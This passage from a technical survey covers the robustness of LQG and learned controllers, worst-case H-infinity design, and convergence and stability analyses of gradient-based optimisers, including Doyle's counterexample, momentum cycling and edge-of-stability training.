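dx̂₁/dt = x̂₁ + x̂₂ + d·(y − x̂₁)

dx̂₂/dt = x̂₂ + u + d·(y − x̂₁)

Now let the actuator be slightly stronger or weaker than the model assumes, so that the plant receives m·u while the filter still assumes u. The loop has four states, and it can be stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive. Two of these coefficients depend on m:

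1 − (m − 1)·d·f > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f > 0

The first condition requires m to be below 1 + 1/(d·f). With unit weights, q = σ = 1, both gains are 4.24 and this upper limit is 1.056. The complete stability test gives a lower limit of 0.92. An actuator 6% stronger or 8% weaker than specified makes this optimal loop unstable. If the same regulator gain acts on the true states, the loop is stable for every m above 0.47.

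The phase margin falls from 62 degrees to 3.4. The loop can tolerate about 9 degrees of lag, somewhat more than that margin, but the fast dynamics that Rohrs and colleagues added to their standard example introduce nearly that much. With those dynamics in the plant, a half-percent loss of gain is enough to make the loop unstable.

The estimation error explains the loss. Write e for the true state minus the estimate. Subtracting the filter from the plant and leaving out the noise gives

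de₁/dt = (1 − d)·e₁ + e₂

de₂/dt = −d·e₁ + e₂ + (m − 1)·u

When m = 1, the last term vanishes and the estimation error dies out whatever the controller does. The regulator and filter can then be designed separately, and the loop is stable if both are. When m differs from 1, every action produces an estimation error, which changes the next action. The strength of this second feedback path is proportional to (m − 1)·d·f, so the product of the two gains appears in the stability condition. The cost function averages over the noise but not over m, so it does not penalize this path.

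Heavier weights shrink the margin further because they raise both gains. A large q makes the controller regulate more tightly, and a large σ makes the filter rely more on its measurements. With q = σ = 100, the upper limit on m is 1.0067, and with 10,000 it is 1.0001. Lighter weights hardly help, because f and d never fall below 4, so the limit never exceeds 1.0625.

The fragility also depends on where the disturbance enters. In Doyle's plant it pushes both states equally. If the designer instead models it as entering only through the actuator, next to u, and sets σ to a million, the resulting loop is stable for m from about 0.52 to 6, which recovers most of the LQR margins. Control engineers do this deliberately and call it *loop transfer recovery*. LQG controllers can therefore be robust, but their optimality doesn't guarantee it, so an engineer has to check each one.

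### The same problem as reinforcement learning

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used Doyle's plant to test whether learning without a model avoids the problem of model errors. They discretised the plant with a step of 0.1 seconds and set both q and σ to 1,000. The reward at each step was the negative of the LQG cost, and the agent observed only the noisy measurement. Its policy was a linear filter with two internal states and four adjustable parameters, which they tuned by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points.

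The exact LQG solution to this version is stable for m between 0.9802 and 1.0007, with a phase margin of 0.07 degrees. The best trained policy had an LQG cost 8.3% higher and was stable for m between 0.9633 and 1.0109, with a phase margin of 0.33 degrees. Its upper margin is about fifteen times as wide as the optimal controller's, but still only about 1%. This policy came from an incomplete search, and more training would have moved it towards the optimal controller and its narrower margins.

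Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the rewards and gradients exactly from the model instead of estimating them from simulated runs, which corresponds to a learner with unlimited data. They also drew the random starting points from a region that contains the optimal parameters. Both choices favour the learner, which strengthens the negative result that a learner that solves the stated problem well produces a controller with the same lack of margin as the optimal one. The training data come from one value of m, so failing at 1.02·m does not lower a policy's reward.

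Their remedy was to change the plant during training by multiplying each action by 1 + δ, with δ drawn uniformly between −b and b for each collection of data. They repeated the training for b = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and measured robustness by the *disk margin*, which covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. Both the disk margin and the cost on the unperturbed plant grew with b. An unstable loop has an infinite long-run average cost, so in the ideal form of the method, a policy with a finite average cost over the perturbations must be stable for almost every gain in the range.

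A simplified model of a flexible aircraft showed the same pattern. The policy had fewer internal states than the optimal controller, so the search could not reach the LQG solution. In 25 trials without perturbations, the disk margins ranged from 1.013 to 1.31, where 1 means no tolerance. The simpler policy sometimes had a usable margin, but only by chance. The perturbations again improved robustness but raised the cost. Venkataraman and Seiler left a theoretical explanation of these results to future work.

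The margins in Doyle's example shrink as the disturbance grows, so adding more random disturbance would have been a mistake. A disturbance such as a gust of wind pushes the plant regardless of what the controller does, whereas the effect of an error in the actuator's gain grows with the control action and feeds back into the loop.

*React to Surprises* (2025) later trained neural networks on the same problem. Networks added to a base controller never came near the optimal cost, and training often produced unstable policies because the optimum lies close to the edge of the stable set. A second architecture, which can represent only policies that stabilise the modelled plant, performed well over long runs at every stage of training. But its stability guarantee holds only for the modelled plant, and as such a network approaches the optimal LQG cost, it approaches a controller with almost no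 stability margin.

Fragile problems also need more data. Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess cost of any algorithm that learns an LQG controller from recorded trajectories, even if its policy uses a long history of measurements. In their variant of Doyle's example, r is both the penalty on the action and the variance of the sensor noise. With N trajectories, the bound is proportional to 1/(N·r^(3/2)) once N is large enough, so making r a hundred times smaller requires a thousand times as many trajectories to keep the bound the same. A better sensor makes learning harder here because it leads to a more aggressive optimal controller.

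*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG controller designed from a sufficiently accurate model stabilises the true plant. This is consistent with the lack of a guaranteed margin, because the required accuracy depends on the particular plant and weights, whereas a guaranteed margin would have to hold for all of them.

### Designing for the worst case

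Control theorists responded to Doyle's result by changing what the designer minimises. LQG minimises the average cost under random noise. *H-infinity control* instead minimises the most harm an adversary could do by choosing the disturbance, subject to a limit on the disturbance's total energy. For a linear loop, this worst case equals the *H-infinity norm*, the largest factor by which the loop amplifies a sinusoid of any frequency.

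The *small-gain theorem* explains why the norm measures robustness. If two stable systems are connected in a loop and the product of their largest amplification factors is below 1, a signal gets weaker each time it goes round, so the loop is stable. Here, one system is the unknown modelling error δ, and the other is the rest of the loop, from δ's output back to δ's input. If the norm of the rest is below γ, the loop is stable for every stable error of size up to 1/γ. The error can be a wrong gain, a lag or an unmodelled fast vibration.

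In Doyle's example with unit weights, the norm is d·f = 17.9, with the peak at zero frequency. The theorem therefore guarantees stability for relative errors of up to 1/17.9, or 5.6%, which is exactly the upper gain margin found above. The loop can lose 7.9% of its gain before becoming unstable, but the theorem's bound is smaller because it covers errors of every phase. With both states measured, LQR lowers the norm to 1.89 and raises the tolerated error to 53%. No controller can achieve a norm below 1 for this plant, because an error of −100% disconnects the actuator and the plant is unstable on its own.

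Designing purely for the worst case worsens average performance. For the earlier scalar plant, x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) + w(t), a norm measures how strongly the disturbance can affect state and action together. The LQR gain of 0.79 gives a norm of 2.15 and an average cost of 1.95. The gain k = 1.2 gives the smallest norm of any fixed gain, 1.56, but raises the average cost by 25%, to 2.44. A compromise called *mixed design* keeps the norm below a chosen γ and minimises an upper bound on the average cost within that limit.

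### Policy gradients under a robustness constraint

Reinforcement learning algorithms that descend the gradient of the cost are naturally protected against instability in the LQR problem. In the scalar example, the cost goes to infinity as k approaches 0.2 or 2.2, the edges of the stable range. An algorithm that starts inside this range and takes small enough gradient steps therefore stays inside it.

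Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019) showed in *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* that mixed design lacks this protection, because the cost can stay finite at the edge of the constraint. In the scalar example with γ = 2, the constraint allows gains k between 0.86 and 1.36. The mixed cost is 2.78 at k = 1.3 and 2.64 at the lower edge. A step from k = 1.3 can therefore reduce the cost and still end at the edge, and a slightly longer step leaves the robust set.

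They analysed three gradient methods for plants whose full state is measured. Two of them, the natural policy gradient and the Gauss–Newton method, rescale the gradient so that every iterate satisfies the constraint without projection or a penalty. Both converge to the best policy from any starting policy that satisfies the constraint. The survey *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (2022) stresses that this behaviour depends on both the problem and the algorithm, so a different optimiser may not share it.

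More recent work has mostly studied the optimisation landscape of these problems. Pai, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control*, prove for full-state measurements that every policy with zero gradient is globally optimal, even when the cost and the robustness constraint apply to different outputs. An algorithm therefore can't get stuck at a suboptimal policy, although with different outputs and a tight constraint there may be no policy with zero gradient. *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (2026) studies how fast an algorithm converges when it minimises the H-infinity norm itself and can only evaluate the norm, not differentiate it.

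Doyle's difficulty arises when the controller receives only partial measurements, and theory for that case is newer. Soleymani and Jaillet (2026), in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, consider controllers with internal states that receive only the measurements. They prove that, within certain bounded sets of these controllers, any controller that nearly satisfies the conditions for a minimum has a nearly minimal norm. This result gives convergence rates for search algorithms. The theorems concern optimisation for linear plants and don't bound the number of experiments a learner would need on a machine with unknown dynamics.

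### Objective, training distribution or constraint

Researchers disagree about where in the design process to account for robustness. Changing the objective is the easiest option because the training code stays the same. Venkataraman and Seiler note that a smaller state penalty improves the margins in Doyle's example, but they warn that the right change can be hard to find in more complex problems. Even in this example, the improvement is small. With σ fixed at 1,000, as in their experiment, reducing the state penalty to almost nothing raises the upper limit on m in the continuous-time version only from 1.0009 to 1.0074.

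*Risk-sensitive* control does better by minimising the logarithm of the average of an exponential of the cost. For small risk parameters β, this adds a penalty on the variance. Zhang and colleagues show that, with the full state measured, this objective is well defined only for policies whose H-infinity norm is below 1/√β. Choosing β = 0.25 therefore imposes the same limit of 2 as in the scalar example. So for linear plants, an objective can contain a worst-case constraint that the average quadratic cost lacks.

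Perturbing the plant during training is the one-parameter case of *domain randomisation*, training in a simulator whose physical parameters vary at random. It needs no formula for the norm and works with any simulator, but the result depends on how the randomness is drawn. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) distinguishes parameters drawn once per plant from noise drawn afresh at every time step, which gives robustness mostly in an average sense. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, find that drawing new plants at every gradient step gives better and more consistent controllers than training on a fixed sample. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) presents sets of plants that a policy with a short memory can stabilise but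 no fixed gain can, so randomisation may fail because the policy is too simple.

An explicit constraint is useful because its guarantee extends to plants nobody sampled. Training a policy with gains between 0.9 and 1.1 does not expose it to delays or vibrations, so its tolerance of them has to be measured. A bound on the norm covers all of these model errors up to a stated size. To use it, the designer needs a model good enough to calculate the norm and a defensible estimate of the size of the error. An overestimate makes the controller needlessly cautious, while an underestimate can leave the real plant outside the guarantee.

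The amount of data available may matter more than which approach the designer chooses. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the approaches on LQR problems with an estimated model. With little data, robust control performed better because it could stabilise the plant despite a coarse estimate. With plenty of data, domain randomisation over a suitable distribution reduced the excess cost as fast as *certainty equivalence*, which designs the controller as if the estimated model were correct. That result assumes that the true plant is among the models the learner can fit. Lee and colleagues give a variant of Doyle's example in which the learner has one actuator coefficient wrong by ε and cannot correct it. Its excess cost stays proportional to ε²/r^(3/2) however much data it collects.

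## Gradient descent and momentum analysed as feedback systems

The small-gain theorem splits a loop into a known part and an unknown part, and needs only a bound on the unknown one. The same idea works for the algorithms that train policies and neural networks. *Gradient descent* reduces a loss f by repeatedly moving the parameters x a short way down its slope:

x(t+1) = x(t) − α·u(t), with u(t) = ∇f(x(t))

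The first equation is a known linear system, and the second is an unknown nonlinear component in feedback with it. The step size α acts as the loop gain. Convergence to the minimum is asymptotic stability, and a class of losses takes the place of the uncertainty set.

In their opinion paper *Towards a Systems Theory of Algorithms*, Dörfler, He and colleagues (2024) argue that control theorists should study algorithms in general this way. They are most interested in algorithms that exchange data with their surroundings while running. For example, the solver inside an MPC controller may have time for only a few steps before it must deliver an action. The plant moves while the solver is still converging, so a stability proof has to cover the plant and the solver together. The adaptive laws from the X-15 section also adjust their gains while the aircraft responds. Gradient descent on a fixed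 loss is easier to analyse because nothing outside the algorithm changes.

### The step-size limit

Take one parameter and the loss f(x) = λx²/2, which has curvature λ everywhere. Its gradient is λx, so

x(t+1) = (1 − αλ)·x(t)

This is the scalar plant from the first section with a = 1 and feedback gain αλ. It converges exactly when 1 − αλ lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive step size means α < 2/λ. Above that limit, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

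A quadratic loss with many parameters has many curvatures, which are the eigenvalues of its *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives. The corresponding directions evolve separately. If the curvatures lie between m and L, the steepest direction sets the limit, α < 2/L, and the error shrinks at every step by at least the factor

ρ = max(|1 − αm|, |1 − αL|)

For curvatures between m = 1 and L = 25, a step of 1/25 gives ρ = 0.96. The best step is 2/(L + m) = 1/13, which makes the flattest and steepest directions converge equally fast and gives ρ = 0.923.

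### Replacing the gradient with an inequality

Most losses aren't quadratic, so their gradients aren't linear and the eigenvalue calculation no longer applies. Lur'e and Postnikov studied this problem in control theory in 1944. They considered a known linear system in feedback with an uncertain nonlinear one and looked for conditions that guarantee stability for every admissible nonlinearity. The modern tool is the *integral quadratic constraint* (IQC), a quadratic inequality that the inputs and outputs of the unknown component always satisfy. The analyst replaces the component with this inequality and proves stability for all signals that satisfy it. The proof covers the real component because it produces only such signals.

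Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, adapted this tool to give convergence rates. They consider *strongly convex* losses, whose curvature is at least some m > 0 everywhere, and also assume that it never exceeds L. With one parameter, and x measured from the minimum, the gradient u must then lie between m·x and L·x:

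(u − m·x)·(L·x − u) ≥ 0

To prove a rate ρ for gradient descent, it is enough to find a number c ≥ 0 such that, for all x and u,

(x − αu)² − ρ²x² + c·(u − m·x)·(L·x − u) ≤ 0

The third term is never negative for a real gradient, so the first two must sum to zero or less. The squared error therefore shrinks by at least ρ² at each step. The left-hand side is a quadratic form in x and u, so the condition is that the following matrix has no positive eigenvalue:

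[1 − ρ² − c·m·L, c·(L + m)/2 − α; c·(L + m)/2 − α, α² − c]

For m = 1, L = 25 and α = 1/25, choosing ρ = 0.96 and c = 0.0032 makes the diagonal entries of the matrix −0.0016 and the off-diagonal entries 0.0016. Its eigenvalues are 0 and −0.0032, so it is negative semidefinite, which completes the proof.

So the rate for quadratics holds for every strongly convex loss with the same curvature limits. It holds even if an adversary changes the loss at every step, as long as all the losses have the same minimum, because the inequality constrains each step separately. With many parameters, the products become inner products and the matrix stays the same size. Algorithms with more memory need a slightly larger matrix and a quadratic function of their whole state in place of x². A computer then searches for the smallest ρ with a valid certificate. Lessard and his co-authors report that a typical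 problem of this kind takes less than 10 milliseconds to solve on a laptop.

### Momentum that never settles

*Momentum*, or the heavy-ball method, adds a fraction β of the previous movement to each step:

x(t+1) = x(t) − α·∇f(x(t)) + β·(x(t) − x(t−1))

For quadratics with curvatures between 1 and 25, the best tuning is a step size of α = 1/9 and a momentum coefficient of β = 4/9, which gives an asymptotic rate of 0.667. If the algorithm starts at rest, it reduces the error by a factor of 1,000 in at most 27 steps, compared with 87 for gradient descent with its best step size. No algorithm of this general form can guarantee a better rate on strongly convex losses.

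The search for a certificate gave a much less favourable result for this method. With the inequality above, Lessard and colleagues could certify the momentum method only up to a ratio L/m of about 6. A second inequality, which uses the fact that consecutive gradients come from the same loss, raised this to about 18. A failed search does not prove instability, because these conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. But it suggested looking for a counterexample above 18, and they found one at 25. Its gradient is

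- 25x for x < 1
- x + 24 for x between 1 and 2
- 25x − 24 for x ≥ 2

The gradient is continuous and its slope is always 1 or 25, so the loss is strongly convex with a single minimum at 0. If the method starts at rest at x = 3.3, where the gradient is 58.5, the first step goes to −3.2. The next iterates are 2.80, 0.36, −1.72, 2.13, 0.59 and −1.73, and they approach a repeating cycle of three values, 0.65, −1.80 and 2.12.

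None of the three values lies in the middle section, so a small deviation from the cycle evolves exactly as it would on a quadratic of curvature 25 and dies out at the rate of 0.667 that made the tuning appealing. The minimum also has a region of attraction. A run that starts at rest at 0.5 never leaves the first section and converges to 0.

The algorithm can cycle because the ratio of gradient to position varies. The ratio is 25 at the first two points and about 13.7 at the third, so the algorithm behaves like a linear loop whose gain keeps switching. The loop would be stable if the gain stayed at either value. Switching does not destabilise gradient descent, because each step multiplies the error by a single number with absolute value below 1. Momentum also stores the previous position, and switching between stable loops can sustain an oscillation when there are two stored numbers.

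### Speed and robustness

Doyle's LQG controller was optimal for one plant, but small changes to that plant could make the loop unstable. The momentum tuning is optimal for all quadratic losses with curvatures between 1 and 25, yet it fails to converge on a loss whose curvature varies from point to point within those limits. Each quadratic has constant curvature, so even this large uncertainty set omits a kind of variation that affects stability.

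*Nesterov's accelerated method* also uses momentum, but it evaluates the gradient at the point to which the momentum alone would carry the parameters. For m = 1 and L = 25, the guaranteed error factors per step are:

| Method | On quadratics | On all strongly convex losses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step 1/25 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gradient descent, step 1/13 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| Nesterov, standard tuning | 0.80 | 0.894 |
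| Momentum, tuned for quadratics | 0.667 | None, can cycle |

The value of 0.894 comes from Nesterov's proof, and the matrix method improves it slightly. Momentum can also be retuned to converge on the whole class, using α = 1/L and a suitable β, but when L/m is large, its guaranteed speed is only comparable to that of gradient descent.

Gradient errors create a similar trade-off. If each computed gradient can be wrong by up to a fraction δ of its size, the worst case multiplies the steepest curvature by 1 + δ, so stability on a quadratic requires α·(1 + δ)·L < 2. With L = 25, the faster step size of 1/13 tolerates errors below 4%, while 1/25 tolerates errors below 100%. These limits are gain margins. Lessard and colleagues found the same trade-off for strongly convex losses, where an error of 1% is enough to destabilise the fastest step size once L/m exceeds 100.

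They then searched a family of algorithms with one step size and two momentum parameters, and kept the one with the fastest certified rate for each error level. With errors of 1%, the number of steps grew roughly as the square root of L/m, as for Nesterov's method. With errors of 50%, it grew roughly as L/m to the power 0.75, which is still slower than for gradient descent, where it grows in proportion to L/m.

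### Algorithmic stability

Convergence to the minimum of the training loss doesn't establish that the result works on new examples. In 2002, Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced a form of algorithmic stability that does. Let A(S) be the rule that algorithm A learns from a sample S, and f(A(S); z) its loss on an example z. The algorithm is *ε-uniformly stable* if, for every z and any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example,

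E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε

where the average is over the algorithm's own random choices. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, give a short proof that this limits the expected gap between training and test loss:

1. Draw a fresh example z′ from the same distribution as the training example z, and let S′ be the sample with z′ in place of z.
2. The two examples are interchangeable, so the average loss of A(S) on z equals the average loss of A(S′) on z′. Both are losses on an example that the algorithm trained on.
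3. A(S) and A(S′) come from samples that differ in one example, so their average losses on z′ differ by at most ε.
4. A(S) never saw z′, so its average loss on z′ is its expected loss on new data.

Averaging over all training examples shows that expected training loss and expected test loss differ by at most ε. This bound holds on average over samples, so unlike Hoeffding's bound in the first section, it gives no failure probability for a single sample, but it also doesn't require counting the candidate rules.

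Stability in this sense is separate from convergence. Suppose gradient descent fits a prediction w·x to 100 examples, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 1. In 99 examples, both x and the target are 0, so they don't affect w. The last has x = 0.1 and target 1. The loss is half the mean squared error, so its curvature is 0.1²/100 = 0.0001 and the step-size limit is 20,000. The step size is far below this limit, and the loop converges to w = 10. Changing the last target to −1 would make it converge to −10 instead, which changes the prediction at x = 1 by 20. After 100 steps, however, w is only about 0.1 or −0.1, which is far from the minimum but depends much less on that example.

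Hardt and colleagues use this dependence on training time in their analysis of *stochastic gradient descent*, which computes each gradient from one randomly chosen example. Imagine two runs with the same random choices, on samples of size n that differ in one example. Suppose that the loss on each example is convex, with curvature at most L and gradients no larger than G. Most steps use an example that both samples share. If α is at most 2/L, the step-size limit derived above, such a step can't move the runs further apart. With probability 1/n, a step uses the differing example and separates them by up to 2αG. After T steps, this gives

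ε ≤ 2G²αT/n

With G = 1, α = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten. More steps usually reduce the optimisation error but raise this bound, so the best guarantee comes from an intermediate number of steps. For a strongly convex loss, the bound is 2G²/(m·n) however long training lasts, provided the algorithm keeps its parameters in a bounded region and uses a step of at most 1/L.

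For neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, the theorem requires step sizes that shrink at least as fast as c/t. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, with L = 100, G = 1, 10,000 examples and 100,000 steps. With c = 1 the bound is about 9, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. With c = 0.01 the bound falls to 0.009, but the 100,000 steps then add up to only twelve steps of size 0.01. For realistic training runs, the theorem is more useful as evidence that shorter training helps than as a source of numerical bounds.

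### The edge of stability

Both kinds of analysis assume a fixed limit on the curvature and choose the step size α accordingly. But Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that when gradient descent trains real networks using the full training set at every step, the largest curvature, or *sharpness*, settles just above 2/α. The loss goes up and down from one step to the next but falls over longer periods.

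*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows one such run, in which an image-recognition network was trained with a step size of 0.01. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/0.01 = 200 at about step 2,900. The parameters then oscillated along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as the quadratic theory predicts, and the loss began to rise. But the parameters then moved to a region where the sharpness was below 200, and the oscillation faded instead of diverging. Similar episodes recurred throughout the rest of training.

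A smaller step size therefore doesn't give a lasting stability margin. Halving the step size doubles the limit on sharpness, but with enough training the sharpness can rise to the new limit too. This rise also weakens stability bounds for nonconvex losses. At the limit, α times the sharpness is 2, and the general worst-case estimate allows the distance between two runs to triple at every step.

The explanation in *Self-Stabilization* (2022) is a negative feedback loop that a quadratic lacks. A model with two parameters shows how it works. Let the loss be s·x²/2 − b·s, so that s is the curvature in the x direction and b > 0 is a constant push towards higher curvature. Gradient descent gives

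x(t+1) = (1 − αs(t))·x(t)

s(t+1) = s(t) + α·(b − x(t)²/2)

While s is below 2/α, x shrinks and s rises. Once s exceeds 2/α, x oscillates with growing amplitude, and s falls again when x² exceeds 2b. The rises and falls in s cancel when x² averages 2b. The model only applies locally, since its loss has no minimum, but the Taylor expansion of any smooth loss contains the same term. An oscillation of size x adds x²/2 times the gradient of the sharpness to the ordinary gradient, so each step also descends the sharpness. The MH-96 autopilot's gain also rose until an oscillation appeared, but its engineers designed that feedback, whereas in neural networks it comes from the shape of the loss.

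### Recent explanations

The exact oscillation is hard to predict, especially when several curvatures reach 2/α together and the motion becomes chaotic. Cohen, Damian and their co-authors therefore model its average path, which they call the *central flow*. This is ordinary gradient descent in continuous time with an added penalty on sharpness, just strong enough to stop the sharpness from rising above 2/α. The derivation is informal, but its equations closely predicted long stretches of training on several types of network. They don't explain why the sharpness rises, and they cover only training on the full dataset, although other researchers have seen similar behaviour with small batches. *Edge Flow* (2026) presents another continuous-time model, which reproduces the individual loss spikes and the oscillation of the sharpness.

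Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, wants to explain why training reaches 2/α from any starting point. Write d for the change in the parameters at one step and r for a weighted average of the curvature along it. An exact Taylor expansion gives

change in loss = −(|d|²/2)·(2/α − r)

The loss therefore falls whenever r is below 2/α and rises whenever it is above. Adding up all the steps and dividing by E, the sum of the squared step lengths, gives

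average of r = 2/α − 2·(total fall in loss)/E

with each r weighted by |d|². The loss can fall only so far, so if E grows without limit and the loss doesn't blow up, the average approaches 2/α. With α = 0.5 and a total fall of 1, for example, the average is within 10% of the threshold of 4 once E reaches 5.

The identity is correct but explains less than Litman claims. On a quadratic with curvature well below 2/α, gradient descent converges, its steps shrink geometrically and E stays finite. The average of r then equals that low curvature. The conclusion holds only for runs that keep taking substantial steps, and the identity doesn't explain why neural network training does.

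A loss with one parameter shows what happens when the steps don't shrink. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses a quartic loss with gradient x³ − x, which has minima at 1 and −1, both with curvature 2. At a step size of 1.1, a minimum is stable only if its curvature is below 2/1.1 = 1.82, so neither is stable. Near x = 1, gradient descent settles into a cycle between 0.81 and 1.12 instead of diverging. The curvature is 0.99 at the first point and 2.74 at the second, and its unweighted average over the interval exactly equals the 2/1.1 limit.

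Other optimisers have different limits. For momentum on a quadratic, the limit is 2(1 + β)/α, or 26 for the tuning above. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) treats the optimiser as a filter and calculates the correction factor with the *root locus*, a classical method for finding the gain at which a loop becomes unstable. In its large-batch experiments, the sharpness followed the corrected limit. But *The Road Taken* (2026) compared several families of optimiser, including Adam, and found that the measured edges deviate systematically from the limits derived for quadratics. Its proposed correction removes most of the differences between optimisers.

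## Learning to regulate an unknown linear system from data

The right step size for gradient descent depends on curvatures that nobody knows beforehand. In the same way, the LQR gain depends on the matrices A and B of the plant

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

and an engineer usually has to estimate them from recordings. Control theorists and learning theorists have proved more about this problem than about any other they share. They have upper bounds on the data an algorithm needs, lower bounds that no algorithm can beat, and examples of plants for which the amount becomes hopeless.

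### Excite, fit and bound the error

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, analysed the whole path from experiment to controller for a plant with n states and p actuators. The engineer starts the plant at zero, applies random Gaussian actions for T steps, records the states, resets the plant and repeats this N times. Least squares then picks the matrices that minimise the sum of the squared one-step prediction errors. With z(t) for the state and action stacked into one vector, Tsiamis and colleagues give the error of the estimates as

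[Â B̂] − [A B] = (Σ w(t)·z(t)ᵀ)·(Σ z(t)·z(t)ᵀ)⁻¹

The disturbances in the first sum partly cancel, so the sum grows like √N, where N is the number of samples. The second sum grows in proportion to N, so the error shrinks as 1/√N. The inverse exists only if the recorded vectors z(t) cover every direction. This is the persistent excitation condition again, and random actions satisfy it.

Within one run, later states contain earlier disturbances, which makes the formula hard to analyse. Dean and colleagues therefore use only the last step of each run in their theorem. Let σ_w and σ_u be the standard deviations of the disturbances and the actions, and let the norm of a matrix be the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If N is at least 8(n + p) + 16·ln(4/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

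‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ 16·(σ_w/σ_u)·√((n + 2p)·ln(36/δ)/N)

The bound for A has √λ in place of σ_u, where λ is the variance of the state in the direction in which actions and disturbances move it least. Both bounds hold simultaneously.

This is the right scaling, since A and B contain n(n + p) unknown numbers and each sample supplies n, but the constants are conservative. For a scalar plant with σ_w = σ_u = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 71/√N, so an error of 0.1 in b requires about 505,000 experiments, while the standard large-sample formula gives about 380. In practice, Dean and colleagues recommend a *bootstrap*, which simulates the estimated plant many times, fits a model to each simulated data set, and takes the 95th percentile of the resulting errors. In their example, this gave about twice the true error. The bootstrap uses all the recorded steps, but its 95% level is approximate, not proven.

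Because of the role of λ, a sluggish, well-damped plant is harder to identify than an unstable one, even though it is easier to control. After six steps of unit-variance actions and disturbances, the state of a plant with a = 1.2 has a variance of 36, while for a = 0.5 the variance is only 2.7. The same number of experiments therefore gives a nearly four times more accurate estimate of a for the unstable plant, because its dynamics amplify the signal.

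### Design for the worst model

Suppose the true matrices lie within ε_A and ε_B of the estimates. Minimising the worst-case cost over all such plants is computationally intractable, so Dean and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it. They derive the bound by treating the model error as an extra feedback path around the estimated loop and applying the small-gain theorem.

The scalar case shows the calculation. Under u = −k·x, the estimated loop multiplies the state by c = â − b̂·k and amplifies a disturbance by at most 1/(1 − |c|). The error path has a gain of at most ε_A + ε_B·k. The true loop is stable if

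γ = (ε_A + ε_B·k)/(1 − |c|) < 1

and its average cost is then at most 1/(1 − γ)² times the cost calculated from the model. The design searches for the controller that makes this product smallest. Dean and colleagues prove that the excess over the lowest achievable cost is at most proportional to the model error, and therefore to 1/√N, once that error is small enough.

The method was tested on a simulated plant with three weakly coupled, slightly unstable states, each with its own actuator. The cost penalised actions a thousand times more than deviations. The optimal policy therefore uses small actions and shrinks the state by only 3 to 4% a step, which leaves little room for model error. The theorem gives no useful guarantee here, because it requires at least 119 runs, and with 119 it bounds the error in B by 11, although B has norm 1. The robust design worked when it used bootstrap error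 estimates. Designing as if the estimated model were exact stabilised the plant in only about 80 of 100 repetitions with data from 60 runs of six steps each.

Those roughly 20 failures came without warning because solving the LQR problem for a wrong model gives a gain that looks as good as any other. With the robust design, the optimiser reports that no solution exists when it can't cover the whole uncertainty set, so the engineer knows to collect more data. The stability condition above can also test gains from other methods, so an engineer can check a certainty-equivalent gain before using it.

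### Why certainty equivalence is so efficient

When the certainty-equivalent controller did stabilise the plant, it often had a lower cost than the robust one. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht explain why. For the scalar plant with unit weights and b = 1, let p be the Riccati solution and k* the optimal gain. Completing the square in the Riccati equation gives, for any action u,

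x² + u² + p·(a·x + u)² = p·x² + (1 + p)·(u + k*·x)²

The left-hand side is the cost of this step plus the best achievable cost afterwards. The last term is therefore the price of deviating from the optimal action once. A policy with gain k deviates by (k* − k)·x at every step, so its average excess cost is

(1 + p)·(k − k*)²·(variance of x)

The gain is a smooth function of the model, so a small model error ε changes the gain in proportion to ε, and the excess cost is proportional to ε². With a = 1.2, an estimate of 1.3 gives a gain of 0.89 instead of 0.79 and a cost 1.5% above the optimum, while an estimate of 1.25 gives a cost 0.4% above it. Since ε shrinks as 1/√N, the excess cost shrinks as 1/N. Cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as much data, whereas under the bound for robust design it would take a hundred times as much.

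That comparison is between two upper bounds, and the bound for robust design looks pessimistic. Suppose that the estimate a = 1.2 is exactly right and b is known, but the engineer allows for an error of ε in a and chooses the fixed gain with the lowest certified cost. This allowance raises the true cost by 3.3% for ε = 0.1, by 0.9% for ε = 0.05 and by 0.25% for ε = 0.025. The excess cost is therefore roughly proportional to ε² here too. At least for this plant, the slower rate in the robust design bound seems to come from the proof.

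The theorems also differ in how small the error must be. For a = 1.2 and b = 1, with the same error ε in the estimates of a and b, Dean and colleagues' condition is ε ≤ 0.066. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove the quadratic rate for certainty equivalence when ε ≤ 1/(54·p⁵), which is 0.00065 here. The quadratic rate is therefore guaranteed only if the model is about a hundred times as accurate as Dean and colleagues require. Mania, Tu and Recht show that no single threshold works for every plant. If a = 1 and b is tiny, an estimate of b = 0 is very accurate, but no controller can be designed from it.

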